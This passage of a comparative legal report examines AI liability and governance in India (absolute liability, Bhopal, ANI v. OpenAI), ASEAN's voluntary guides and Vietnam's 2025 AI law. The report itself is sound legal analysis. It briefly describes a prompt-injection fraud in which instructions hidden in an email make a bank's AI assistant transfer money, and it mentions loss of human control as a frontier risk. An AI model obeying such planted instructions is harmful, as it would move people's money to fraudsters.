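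Judges have been more cautious about scaling damages to company size. In *Deepak Nitrite v. State of Gujarat* (2004), the Supreme Court held that compensation must bear some relation to the harm as well as to the size of the company. A frontier developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars is therefore unlikely to owe damages proportional to its value for one wrong dose.

### Whether advanced AI is a hazardous activity

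The best-known argument for treating AI this way comes from American law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as "abnormally dangerous", a category that brings strict liability and usually covers activities such as blasting. A careful developer can still cause a catastrophe because nobody knows how to make these models reliably safe. Under fault liability, a developer that took reasonable care would not pay for the harm it still caused, so it has too little reason to delay a release or research better safeguards. Weil also proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, because no company could pay for the worst case.

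The Indian rule suits this argument well. The *M.C. Mehta* court relied on the enterprise's superior knowledge of the danger, which a frontier developer also has. Damages that grow with the company's wealth would serve some of the same purpose as Weil's punitive damages. Indian courts have also applied liability without fault outside the chemical industry. In 2002 the Supreme Court held an electricity board liable for the death of a cyclist who rode over a live wire on a flooded road. The board blamed a stranger who had tapped the line to steal power, but the court held that the board should have foreseen this. A developer that blamed a jailbreak would face a similar answer.

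The main argument against applying absolute liability to AI is that its uses are too varied to count as one hazardous activity. Millions of people use chatbots to write letters, translate and revise for exams, and almost all of this is harmless. Chemicals injure people by their physical nature, whereas a chatbot's answer usually injures someone only if a person acts on it. Absolute liability could also keep useful products off the market, because a developer would have to pay for every accident but receives only part of the value that its model creates for others. Indian judges might also prefer to leave such a large change to Parliament. The Public Liability Insurance Act of 1991, which Parliament passed after Bhopal, required companies to insure themselves against accidents with hazardous substances, which do not include software.

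Both sides are partly right, and a court could avoid the problem by defining the activity narrowly. Running a homework chatbot is not inherently dangerous. Testing an agent that can break into computer networks, while it has access to the internet, plausibly is. The claimant would have to persuade the court of the following:

- the particular activity was hazardous or inherently dangerous even with proper care
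- the defendant was the enterprise engaged in it, and not merely a supplier to that enterprise
- the harm resulted from an accident in that activity, and from the danger that made it hazardous

If the hacking agent from the Curitiba example broke into a hospital in Chennai and patients died, a claimant could probably meet all of these conditions. The Reserve Bank's order that banks prepare for cyberattacks using frontier AI would help the claimant, because it shows that an Indian regulator already regards the capability as dangerous. The developer's own test reports would help even more. A Chennai distributor that lost only three days' sales would have a less certain claim, because the rule grew out of cases of death, injury and pollution.

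The Pune patient's claim would probably fail on the first condition. A court might call a medical chatbot hazardous if it gave dosing advice without a doctor's involvement, but extending absolute liability to bad advice would be a big step, and a court could more easily find the operator negligent.

### Bhopal and the foreign parent company

The Bhopal disaster shows how little a strong liability rule can achieve against a foreign company. On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in the city leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. Official compensation records include more than 5,000 deaths, and campaigners put the toll much higher. The plant belonged to an Indian company in which the American corporation Union Carbide held 50.9 per cent of the shares.

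In 1985 India passed a law making the government the sole representative of the victims, and the government sued Union Carbide in New York because American law offered larger damages and better access to the company's documents. It had to argue that Indian courts could not handle the case, while Union Carbide praised those courts and asked the judge to send the case there. In May 1986 Judge John Keenan dismissed the suit, finding that it belonged in Indian courts because the victims, the plant and most of the evidence were in India. He required Union Carbide to accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts and to satisfy any judgment that met basic standards of fairness. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1987 but removed the condition about satisfying the judgment, so India would have to rely on New York's ordinary law on foreign judgments to enforce one.

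India then sued in Bhopal. In December 1987 the district judge ordered Union Carbide to make an interim payment of 3.5 billion rupees, about 270 million dollars, before any trial. The company argued that its Indian subsidiary ran the plant and that a worker had sabotaged it. In April 1988 the High Court of Madhya Pradesh reduced the payment to 2.5 billion rupees but relied on the *M.C. Mehta* rule, under which sabotage is no defence. It also disregarded the subsidiary's separate legal identity because it found that the parent had real control.

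Union Carbide appealed to the Supreme Court and did not pay. In February 1989, with the appeals still pending, the Court approved a settlement of 470 million dollars for all claims, though the Indian government had asked for about 3 billion. No court ever held a trial on Union Carbide's liability, so the absolute liability rule was never tested in the case.

The settlement assumed about 3,000 deaths, but the authorities eventually accepted about 574,000 claims for death and injury. Divided equally, the 470 million dollars would come to about 820 dollars per claim. Most of the injured received 25,000 rupees, and years later they received the same amount again from the fund's interest and exchange gains.

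In 2010 the government filed a curative petition, the last remedy against a Supreme Court judgment, asking for another 78 billion rupees. Five judges rejected it in March 2023. They reasoned that only something like fraud could justify reopening the settlement, and the government had not alleged fraud. In 1991 the court had made the government responsible for any shortfall in compensation, and the judges criticised the government for never buying the insurance it had promised for victims.

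People harmed by a frontier model would have one advantage over the victims of Bhopal, because the developer usually runs the model itself and would find it hard to blame a subsidiary. But Union Carbide owned shares in an Indian company, and a court in Bhopal later seized those shares in the criminal case. A developer that serves Indian users from abroad may own very little in India for a court to seize. The victims of a large accident might then face the same choice as the Bhopal victims, between a long lawsuit and a small settlement.

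### ANI v. OpenAI

A copyright dispute raises the question of whether an Indian court can hear a case against a developer with no servers in India. The news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles and reproducing them in answers. It claimed 20 million rupees (about $232,000), according to the trade blog The New Publishing Standard. According to Bar and Bench's *ChatGPT data not stored in India, Copyright Act does not apply*, OpenAI responded that it stored the data and trained its models outside India, and that the dispute belonged in California.

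Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court ruled in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OPCO LLC* (2026) on 24 July 2026, after 32 hearings according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OPCO LLC*. The 135-page decision concerns only ANI's request for an interim injunction, so its findings are provisional.

According to AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), the judge held that the court could hear the case despite the foreign servers, because ANI is based in Delhi and OpenAI marketed ChatGPT and generated answers for users there. He also held that the Copyright Act could apply to training abroad. He reasoned that storage on a foreign server was the last step in a chain that began when OpenAI accessed ANI's work from India, and that a company should not escape Indian law by choosing where to put its computers. How far the Act governs overseas training remains open for the trial.

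OpenAI still won this stage. The judge found that the training probably counted as "fair dealing", an exception in the Copyright Act for private use and research, among other purposes. He refused the injunction partly because it would harm millions of users and the growth of AI in India. He reasoned that ANI could get money later if it won at trial, and it had already offered OpenAI a licence for 7.5 million dollars.

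Both sides have challenged parts of the ruling. In September, two judges asked OpenAI to respond to ANI's appeal and listed it for 5 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026) reports that on 21 November OpenAI asked the court to rule that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad. That request was due for hearing the same day. ANI replies that the training began with material taken from its website in India, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI挑战印度版权管辖* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the dispute.

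Even if OpenAI wins this point, an injured user in India should still be able to sue there. The patient in Pune would complain about an answer he received and an injury he suffered at home, and consumer law lets him file where he lives. The hospital in Chennai would be in a similar position, because Indian civil procedure lets a court hear a case if part of the cause of action arises in its area. It would not matter that the developer ran its test in California. OpenAI's argument could still help developers when the harm has a weaker connection to India, such as misusing an Indian's medical records to train a model that never repeats them.

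The judge's reasons for refusing the injunction may matter more for safety than his view of the servers. He weighed ChatGPT's public benefits against harm to one company's business. If a claimant asked a court to suspend a model as dangerous, the developer would cite the same millions of users. The claimant should have a stronger reply than ANI did, because damages awarded after a trial can make up for an unpaid licence fee but cannot undo a death.

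## ASEAN's voluntary AI guides

ASEAN has published two AI guides since 2024, and companies are free to ignore both. It has no legislature, so it can't turn them into law, as India's government still could with its own guidelines. It also has no regulator that could fine an AI company. Anyone in the region who wants compensation for harm must rely on national law, which is fairly strict in several member states.

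### How ASEAN makes decisions

ASEAN has eleven members, including Timor-Leste, which joined in October 2025. Under the ASEAN Charter, members decide by consultation and consensus, so a single government can hold up a proposal. Singapore has its own AI testing tools and Vietnam has a binding AI law, while Laos and Timor-Leste have few AI specialists, so a text that all members can accept is unlikely to require much.

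ASEAN can also negotiate treaties, but a treaty binds a member only after that member ratifies it. In 2002 the members signed an agreement on cross-border smoke from forest fires, but Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014.

In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), announced in July that members had finished negotiating the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a binding treaty that mentions AI, and planned to sign it in November. Kao described its AI content as cooperation that prepares for regulation, so the treaty seems unlikely to require developers to test models or report accidents.

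### The 2024 guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* on 2 February 2024. The guide is mainly for organisations that develop or deploy AI, but it also includes recommendations for governments (ASEAN, 2024). It covers commercial uses of "traditional" AI, meaning systems that predict, recommend or classify. It has only a few pages on the risks of generative AI and future work, so it hardly applied to chatbots, although ChatGPT had been released more than a year earlier.

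The guide has seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. They are too general to settle many disputes. Under the safety principle, for example, a deployer should assess risks and test a system before launch, but the guide does not specify what result counts as safe enough.

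The advice on human oversight is more concrete. A company estimates how likely and how severe the harm from its system could be, then chooses among three levels of control:

| Level | Who decides | ASEAN's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | The AI recommends and a person decides | A doctor uses a prediction to make a diagnosis |
| Human-over-the-loop | The AI acts while a person watches and can step in | A driver supervises a self-driving car |
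| Human-out-of-the-loop | The AI acts alone | A shopping site recommends products |

ASEAN recommends that high-risk systems generally have a human in the loop. It also warns that people who approve a machine's output all day may stop checking it.

A wrong dose of methotrexate can kill, so the arthritis patient's health app looks like a high-risk system. If its operator followed the guide, a pharmacist would approve each answer about doses before the patient saw it, and would probably notice that "once a day" was wrong. But few operators would pay for that. The guide also lets companies rate the risk of their own systems and consider whether human involvement is operationally feasible, so an operator could decide that a disclaimer was enough.

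An annex contains a risk assessment template that ASEAN adapted from a self-assessment guide by Singapore's data protection regulator. Its questions include how likely and severe the harm could be, whether the training data represent the people the system will serve, and how staff could take control of a safety-critical system. The template lists measures to "consider" beside each question, except the one on whether the data are up to date, where the entry is "N.A." The company keeps the completed template, whereas under Brazil's bill a regulator would see the assessment for a high-risk system.

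The guide does not change anyone's legal duties. On generative AI, it describes the allocation of responsibility and liability only as an area "worth exploring". In a negligence case, a claimant could still argue that a careful company would have done an assessment that every ASEAN government had endorsed, and a company could produce its completed template to show that it had been careful.

### Drafting and the European campaign

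Most of what is public about the drafting comes from Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions*, which describes a confidential draft from October 2023. ASEAN had sent the draft to Meta, IBM, Google and other technology companies for comment. Unlike the EU's planned AI Act, it contained no category of unacceptable risk. It advised companies to assess risks and train staff but left the details to the companies and local regulators. An IBM vice president was pleased that it resembled the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency, NIST.

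Earlier in 2023, EU officials had toured Asia to persuade governments to follow the EU in adopting AI rules, such as a duty to disclose AI-generated content. They had little success in Southeast Asia. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the EU was regulating before anyone fully understood the technology's benefits and harms. A European Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission wanted similar principles, not full harmonisation.

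There is little evidence that the companies influenced the guide. The draft they received already had no banned uses, and nobody has published their comments. CDOTrends' *Can AI Be Good?* (2024) describes several years of consultation with companies and technical experts, so they may have shaped earlier versions. ASEAN governments also had their own reasons for a loose text. They wanted investment, and their laws on censorship and hate speech differ so much that a common list of banned uses would have been hard to agree on. American business was content with the result, and the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* praises the light-touch approach as pragmatic rather than fear-based.

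Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, wanted binding regional rules. In January 2024 he proposed an ASEAN framework modelled on his country's draft legislation, according to the German broadcaster DW. He suggested that the Philippines could pursue it when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. But the country's AI project as chair was a declaration on helping small businesses use AI, Kao reported.

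### The 2025 guide on generative AI

In January 2025 ASEAN (2025) published an expanded guide on generative AI. It is written for ASEAN policymakers, so it places even fewer demands on companies than the first guide. It covers nine areas, including data, security and research on AI safety, and for each it lists what ASEAN could explore. It makes no recommendations to national governments.

ASEAN suggests a shared responsibility framework for accountability, like those in cloud computing, where the provider and the customer agree in advance which of them is responsible for what. This would help the developer and the operator of a health app divide the work of testing it, but the framework would be voluntary and would not determine which company pays a patient injured by the app.

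ASEAN also wants developers to give deployers basic safety information, similar to the ingredient list on a food label, as long as developers can protect their trade secrets. It recommends a common understanding of what counts as an AI incident and how to report one, but does not propose a regional body to receive the reports.

The most useful idea is probably a set of regional tests in Southeast Asian languages. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Khmer or Javanese, and a developer in California has little commercial reason to check. The guide gives Project Moonshot, a free testing toolkit from Singapore, as an example of a tool that could be used for such testing.

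One page covers *frontier risks*, the dangers of the most advanced models. ASEAN mentions models helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks, loss of human control, and systems that pursue goals harmful to people, but it treats these as long-term risks that are "not widespread in ASEAN at this time". That was a weak reason to wait even then, because a model on an American server can help someone attack a bank in Jakarta as easily as a bank in New York.

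The consulting firm Accenture, which sells AI services, advised on the 2025 guide. Accenture's internal AI programme is one of the guide's four case studies, and the guide's estimate of generative AI's economic value comes from an Accenture report. These ties do not make the advice wrong, but ASEAN could have consulted someone with less commercial interest in AI.

### The AI Safety Network

On 26 October 2025 ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on an ASEAN AI Safety Network, known as ASEAN AI SAFE. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had led the network's feasibility study. *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), a statement from the Malaysian government agency MyDIGITAL, lists the network's tasks as building skills, promoting research and spreading safe practices. The declaration is voluntary and leaves the network's funding and working arrangements to ministers,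 according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

Progress since then has been slow. In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026)). In July Kao promised that ASEAN would formally establish the network within the year. By early December the network did not appear to have published any model tests, incident reports or technical standards.

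The network could still help by passing test results to governments that can't produce their own. Singapore has an AI safety institute, but most other members have nothing comparable. But the network has no power to demand access to a model, so it would depend on developers' goodwill.

Some governments want to go further. In November 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in Manila that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops and who governs it (The Star, *Stronger AI safeguards needed*, 2026). Malaysia also asked to work more closely with China on AI safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). Phar and Li argue in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) that an AI hotline between Washington and Beijing would not protect Southeast Asia from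 the side effects of frontier technology.

Singapore, the next ASEAN chair, plans to promote AI adoption and easier flows of data across borders in the region (Baharudin (2026), *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). It took its safety proposals to the United Nations rather than ASEAN. In September its foreign minister called there for common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international institution (CNA (2026), *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*).

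### Product liability in four member states

The guides do not change national liability law. Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines impose strict liability for defective products. Indonesia's law is closer to presumed fault, because Article 28 of its consumer law lets a business escape liability by proving it was not at fault, though the country is often grouped with the other three. AI does not appear in any of the four statutes.

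| Statute | Does it cover software? | Who may be sued |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Consumer Protection Act 1999 | Unclear, except for software inside a physical product | Producer, own-brand seller or importer; another supplier if it won't identify them |
| Thailand, Unsafe Goods Liability Act 2008 | Unclear; the Act covers movable property made or imported for sale | Producer, company that ordered production, importer or brand owner; a seller that can't identify the source |
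| Philippines, Consumer Act 1992 | Unclear as a product, but the Act also makes suppliers of defective services strictly liable | Filipino or foreign manufacturer, importer or service supplier; a seller if the maker is unknown |
| Indonesia, Consumer Protection Law 1999 | Probably, since "goods" include intangible things; the law also covers services | Any business operating in Indonesia; an importer if the foreign supplier has no local agent |

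The arthritis patient would probably do best in the Philippines. Its rules on defective products and services follow Brazil's consumer code almost word for word, so he could make much the same argument in Manila as in Recife. The Philippine Consumer Act defines a consumer to include the recipient of a service, which should help him if the app was free.

In Malaysia, a claimant would first have to persuade a court that an app is a product. If the court disagreed, the claimant would have to show that the operator had not used reasonable care. If the court agreed, the developer could still argue that science could not yet have revealed the defect, a defence available in Europe but not in the Philippines.

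Thai law has no such defence, and a Thai court can also award punitive damages of up to twice the actual loss if the company knew the product was unsafe, was grossly negligent in not knowing, or learned of the danger after release and did nothing. That last rule would suit AI well if Thai courts accepted software as a product, because a developer can correct a model long after launch.

Indonesia's law covers software most clearly, but its procedure poorly suits a patient harmed by an app. The business must pay compensation within seven days of the transaction, yet the injury may appear only after weeks of wrong doses. If the app had no importer, the patient would also have to show that the foreign developer conducts business in Indonesia.

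### Whether companies changed their conduct

There is no public evidence that any company changed its conduct because of either guide. No frontier developer appears to have said that either guide led it to add a test, delay a launch or withdraw a product. The guides' case studies don't show such a change, because they describe what organisations were already doing. Accenture, for example, started its programme in 2022, two years before the first guide.

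The guides could have some influence that is hard to see. A Thai bank might copy the template's questions into its contracts with AI suppliers, or a ministry might use the guide when drafting regulations, which is one of its purposes. But a developer that already has a safety programme for the American and European markets could follow most of the guides' advice without doing anything new.

Lobbying suggests that companies take binding rules more seriously than voluntary ones. In February 2026, two days before Vietnam's AI law took effect, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked the government for an 18-month moratorium (Kashyap 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*). ASEAN's guides have no deadlines, so companies had no need to ask for a similar delay.

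## Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam has gone much further than ASEAN's voluntary guides by passing a binding AI law on 10 December 2025, when it was a lower-middle-income country. The law took effect on 1 March 2026. It makes businesses that use certain high-risk AI systems pay for harm even if they followed every rule. It requires much less of the foreign companies that train the underlying models.

Vietnam's National Assembly put some AI rules into a law on the digital technology industry in June 2025. In October the Ministry of Science and Technology released a separate AI bill to replace those rules and took comments until 20 October (law firm Baker McKenzie, 2025). Seven weeks later, 429 of 434 deputies voted for the bill (Viet Nam News, *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, told deputies that its safeguards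 drew on the EU and South Korea, and that its support for industry drew on Japan (VietnamPlus, *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*).

Most of the detail is in two later texts. Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, explains how companies should comply, and the prime minister's Decision 33, in force since 15 August, lists the high-risk systems.

### Risk tiers and the high-risk list

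Article 9 of the law sorts AI systems into three risk tiers, according to the government's English translation (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). High-risk systems can significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, or the public interest and national security. Medium-risk systems may confuse or manipulate users who don't realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. All other systems are low-risk.

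The *provider*, meaning the company that puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, classifies the system even if another company built it. Before launching a medium- or high-risk system, the provider must prepare a file on it and notify the ministry through an online portal. The ministry does not approve the launch, and the portal issues an identification code automatically, as Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains. But the ministry can inspect the system later, and can order a new classification or suspend the system if the provider's declaration was wrong or dishonest. Deployers inherit the provider's classification unless they change the system in a way that adds risk.

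Providers have little discretion over which systems count as high-risk, because Decree 142 limits the category to systems on the prime minister's list (Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* reproduces the article). The list has 46 entries, Vietnam Briefing reports. Transport accounts for 31, and the rest cover education, healthcare, banking, the courts, and ethnic and religious affairs (VGP's *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026)). Many entries apply only if a decision rests solely on the AI's output, without meaningful human review, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). A bank can therefore take its credit-scoring tool out of the high-risk category by having an employee properly review each decision.

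A closed list is predictable, but it produces odd results. The healthcare entries cover surgery and robots, so they do not seem to include the arthritis patient's health app. The education entries include study apps that generate lessons from uncontrolled data sources, which could describe almost any tutor built on a model trained on the open web. A homework chatbot may face stricter rules than a chatbot that recommends doses. The list also has no entry for hiring, which Brazil's bill treats as high-risk.

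### Duties before and after launch

A high-risk system needs a *conformity assessment* before anyone uses it, and another after any significant change. The assessor checks that the provider manages risks, uses suitable data, keeps technical files and logs, and has designed the system so that people can oversee it and step in. An independent body must certify some of the systems on the list. For the others, the provider may do the assessment itself or pay someone else to do it. In either case, the provider publishes the result on the portal but does not have to reveal source code or model parameters.

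Self-assessment is cheap and suits a country with few specialists, but it relies on the provider's honesty. Independent certification would be a stronger check if there were enough certifiers. According to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), it was still unclear in May 2026 which organisations were licensed to certify.

The transparency duties apply much more widely. A provider must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated sound, images and video. A deployer that publishes AI content, including text, must tell the public if the content could mislead them about real people or events, and must visibly label deepfakes. The exceptions include grammar correction, translation, internal use and research, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*.

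Incident reporting also applies to every tier. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Viet An Law sets out the deadlines, which run from the moment the company confirms the incident:

- 72 hours for a preliminary report on an emergency or a loss of control
- five working days for a preliminary report on any other serious incident
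- another 15 days for a report on what the company did about it

The provider files the report, or the deployer does if nobody can reach the provider. Reporting does not count as an admission of fault, which removes one reason not to report. The decree's final deadlines are looser than those in earlier drafts, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026), but Brazil's bill sets no deadlines at all.

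Like India's Guidelines, Vietnam's rules define an incident in two ways. The law includes events that merely pose a risk of significant harm. The decree's list, as the law firms summarise it, covers events that have already caused death, serious damage or disruption. A near miss therefore seems to count only under the law. The law's definition should prevail, since a decree ranks below a law, but a company could use the decree as an excuse not to report a near miss.

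### Foreign companies and general-purpose models

The law applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a legal contact point in the country. If the system needs independent certification, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Foreign providers of medium-risk and low-risk systems need neither. Tilleke & Gibbins points out that the decree does not clarify how these requirements apply to services supplied from abroad.

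A frontier developer that offers its own chatbot to Vietnamese users is the provider of a system, which it would probably class as medium-risk. It would then have to notify the ministry, tell users that they are talking to AI, mark generated images and report serious incidents. It would not need an office or even a contact person in Vietnam, so an injured user would have nobody to sue there.

Vietnam's AI law sets no duties specific to general-purpose models. It mentions them only as something the state wants to build, alongside language models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages. Under the decree, the classification rules apply to a model only if it is a component of a particular system. The law does not require anyone to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and no entry on the high-risk list seems to concern those dangers.

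Many Vietnamese businesses will use frontier models by sending requests from their own software to the developer's servers. If a bank in Ho Chi Minh City uses an American model this way to build an assistant that makes transfers by itself, the system is high-risk, because autonomous banking transactions are on the high-risk list. The bank is the provider because the assistant carries its name, and the deployer because it operates the assistant. It must therefore classify the system, assess it and keep its files.

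The American company is a "developer" under the law because it trains the model and controls its parameters. It would have to help deal with a serious incident, and inspectors could ask it for technical files, logs and training data. But it could argue that the law does not cover it because it sells access from California and takes no part in AI activities in Vietnam. The law is unclear on this point, and the ministry would find it hard to enforce these duties against a company without a local representative.

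The bank also does not have to find out much about the model. Its file needs to include only information it has lawful access to, so it could complete the assessment without knowing how the developer tested for dangerous errors. Banks could demand that information by contract because developers want to sell to them, but a small firm could not.

Article 16 requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure if the prime minister lists them. A listed application probably could not use a model that runs only on servers abroad. The state could then exclude a foreign model from hospitals, for example, without having to show that it was unsafe.

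### Who pays when a high-risk system causes harm

Now suppose the bank's assistant sends a customer's 200 million dong to the wrong account and the money disappears. Article 29 assigns the loss according to its cause:

| Cause of the loss | Who pays the customer |
|---|---|
| A company broke the law | That company, under civil law |
| The system caused harm although everyone followed the rules | The deployer, here the bank |
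| An outsider hacked or unlawfully interfered with the system | The outsider, together with the deployer or provider if either was at fault for letting it happen |
| The customer caused the loss entirely and on purpose | Nobody |
| Force majeure or an emergency | Nobody, unless another law provides otherwise |

A deployer such as the bank must therefore pay even if it passed its conformity assessment, kept perfect logs and had staff watching the system. A careless customer can still claim, because the customer's fault removes the bank's liability altogether only if it was deliberate. Tilleke & Gibbins describes this strict liability as falling on a provider that has complied with the law, but the article in the law puts it on the deployer. A company that supplies the system but doesn't deploy it pays the victim directly only if it was at fault.

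After paying, the bank may ask the provider, the developer or others involved to reimburse it, "subject to any agreement between the parties". The phrase could mean that the bank has a right to reimbursement unless a contract removes it, or that it has the right only if a contract grants it. The difference may not matter much against a frontier developer, because its standard terms will usually limit what it owes. A large bank might negotiate better terms. A private school that uses an AI marking tool probably could not, and would bear the cost of an error in a model it had no way to examine.

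The wording closely follows Article 601 of Vietnam's Civil Code, which covers "sources of extreme danger" such as motor vehicles, power lines, operating factories, explosives and wild animals. The owner or lawful user pays for the harm they cause even without fault, with the same exceptions for harm the victim deliberately caused, force majeure and emergencies. If a thief runs someone over with a stolen lorry, the thief pays, and so does the owner if the owner was at fault for the theft. The AI law applies this scheme to high-risk systems without calling them sources of extreme danger.

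The deployer pays first because the person harmed can find it more easily than the developer. A bank's customer knows the bank, just as someone run over by a lorry can find the haulage company more easily than the engineer who designed the brakes. But a haulier controls most of what makes a lorry dangerous, including its maintenance and its driver. The bank controls where it uses the assistant and how much money the assistant can move, but not how the model behaves. The developer knows the model best, but the rule gives it a reason to prevent errors only if deployers succeed in claiming reimbursement from it.

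The rule on unlawful interference by outsiders leaves a bigger gap. A fraudster can hide instructions in an email that make a bank's AI assistant send him money when it reads them. If a court treats this as unlawful interference, the customer must pursue the fraudster, who has probably vanished, or prove that the bank or the provider was at fault. In Brazil, by contrast, banks are strictly liable for such fraud. This kind of attack is well known, so a bank that gave its assistant free access to accounts should at least struggle to show that it had been careful.

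If the arthritis patient lives in Hanoi, these rules do not help him, because his health app does not seem to be on the list. He would have to show that a company broke the AI law or another law, or rely on consumer law. Consumer law makes sellers liable for defective goods even if they were not at fault, but it may not treat an app as goods.

### What changed between the drafts and the law

The October 2025 drafts were much closer to the European model. Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), a version dated 10 October, differs from the final law on most of the points that matter to frontier developers:

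| Subject | Draft of 10 October 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | AI activities in Vietnam or affecting people there | AI activities in Vietnam |
| Unacceptable risk | A fourth tier, including social scoring and unlawful scraping of faces | A list of prohibited acts without those two |
| General-purpose models | Risk assessment, documentation and information for companies that build on the model | No specific duties |
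| Models with systemic risk | Also adversarial testing, incident reports and notification before launch; the state could ban a model | No specific duties |
| Foreign providers | Local entity or agent for high-risk systems; representative or contact for medium-risk ones | Contact for high-risk systems; local presence or representative only if certification is compulsory |
| Strict liability | Provider and deployer, unless they had taken all the required precautions | Deployer only, with no such defence |
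| Proof | Court may presume causation once the victim shows a loss and a link to the system | No special rule |
| Insurance | Compulsory for high-risk systems, or an equivalent guarantee | Encouraged |

Nearly all of these changes favour foreign developers. Before selling its model in Vietnam, the American company would have had to assess the model's risks under the draft and, if the model had systemic risk, test it adversarially. The draft would also have made the developer, provider and deployer jointly liable when nobody could establish who was at fault for the harm. Victims could then have claimed directly against the developer in the cases where opacity makes it hardest to prove a claim.

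The final law is stricter for deployers, however, because it removes a defence in the draft. Deployers could have avoided strict liability by proving that they had taken the required precautions, as they can under a rule of presumed fault. A Vietnamese hospital or bank that uses AI is therefore worse off than under the draft, while its foreign supplier is better off. Victims are more certain to be paid by the deployer, but they lose the compulsory insurance that would have backed the payment.

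The draft also gave courts express powers to order companies to hand over technical files, and let them hold a refusal against the company. The final law gives inspectors a similar right to information but has no matching rule for private claimants. Since the authorities must publish inspection findings in line with other laws, a victim may have to depend on an inspector investigating first.

The local presence requirement went through more versions. A 6 October draft published by VIBonline (2025) required foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint an authorised representative. After the law passed, the ministry's February 2026 draft decree proposed requiring foreign providers to have local operations, but the government left this out of the final decree, according to Digital Policy Alert.

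It is unclear who asked for any of these changes. Companies could comment on the bill in October 2025, and foreign developers had the most to gain from the new text, but that does not prove they caused the changes. A trade association asked for an 18-month moratorium in February 2026, after the Assembly had voted, and did not get it. The government also had its own reasons to soften the bill. It wants foreign investment and a domestic AI industry, and duties on general-purpose models would one day apply to Vietnamese models too.

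### Deadlines and enforcement in 2026

The ministry had little to enforce in the law's first year. Systems already running on 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Decision 33 also applies the March 2027 deadline to listed systems that companies launch within six months of 15 August 2026. Until their deadlines, these systems can keep running unless the authorities find a risk of serious harm and order a company to suspend or stop one.

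Some duties began sooner. VCI Legal reads the labelling rules as binding from 1 May 2026 with no grace period, although companies with older systems could cite the longer deadline in the law itself. The decree also required these companies to file a transition plan through the portal by the end of June. Tilleke & Gibbins reported that, as of 5 June, the portal had not opened and the government had announced no other formal way to file.

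The AI law contains no scale of fines and leaves administrative penalties to further government rules. A penalty before March 2027 would most likely concern a missing label, an unreported incident or a new system that its provider had not declared. A Vietnamese company would be much easier to penalise than a developer abroad. A customer seeking compensation can take the bank to court without waiting for the ministry to inspect it.

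## The African Union's AI strategy and national laws in Africa

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, adopted an AI strategy in July 2024. Like ASEAN's guides, it creates no legal duties for companies. Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt do not appear to have passed an AI statute, although they received more than 83 per cent of the funding for African AI start-ups in early 2025. People harmed by AI in these four countries must rely on older consumer and data protection laws. South Africa's consumer statute is unusually useful to claimants because its definition of goods includes software.

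### What the Strategy asks of states

The African Union's Executive Council, which consists mostly of foreign ministers, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra at its session of 18 and 19 July 2024. The Strategy has five focus areas: using AI for development, reducing its risks, building skills and infrastructure, cooperating across borders, and attracting investment. It divides these into fifteen action areas. Three of them cover regulation, ethical principles and technical safety standards. Most of the others concern using AI in government, farming, health and schools, or building up what Africa needs to make its own AI, such as data, computing power, skills and start-ups.

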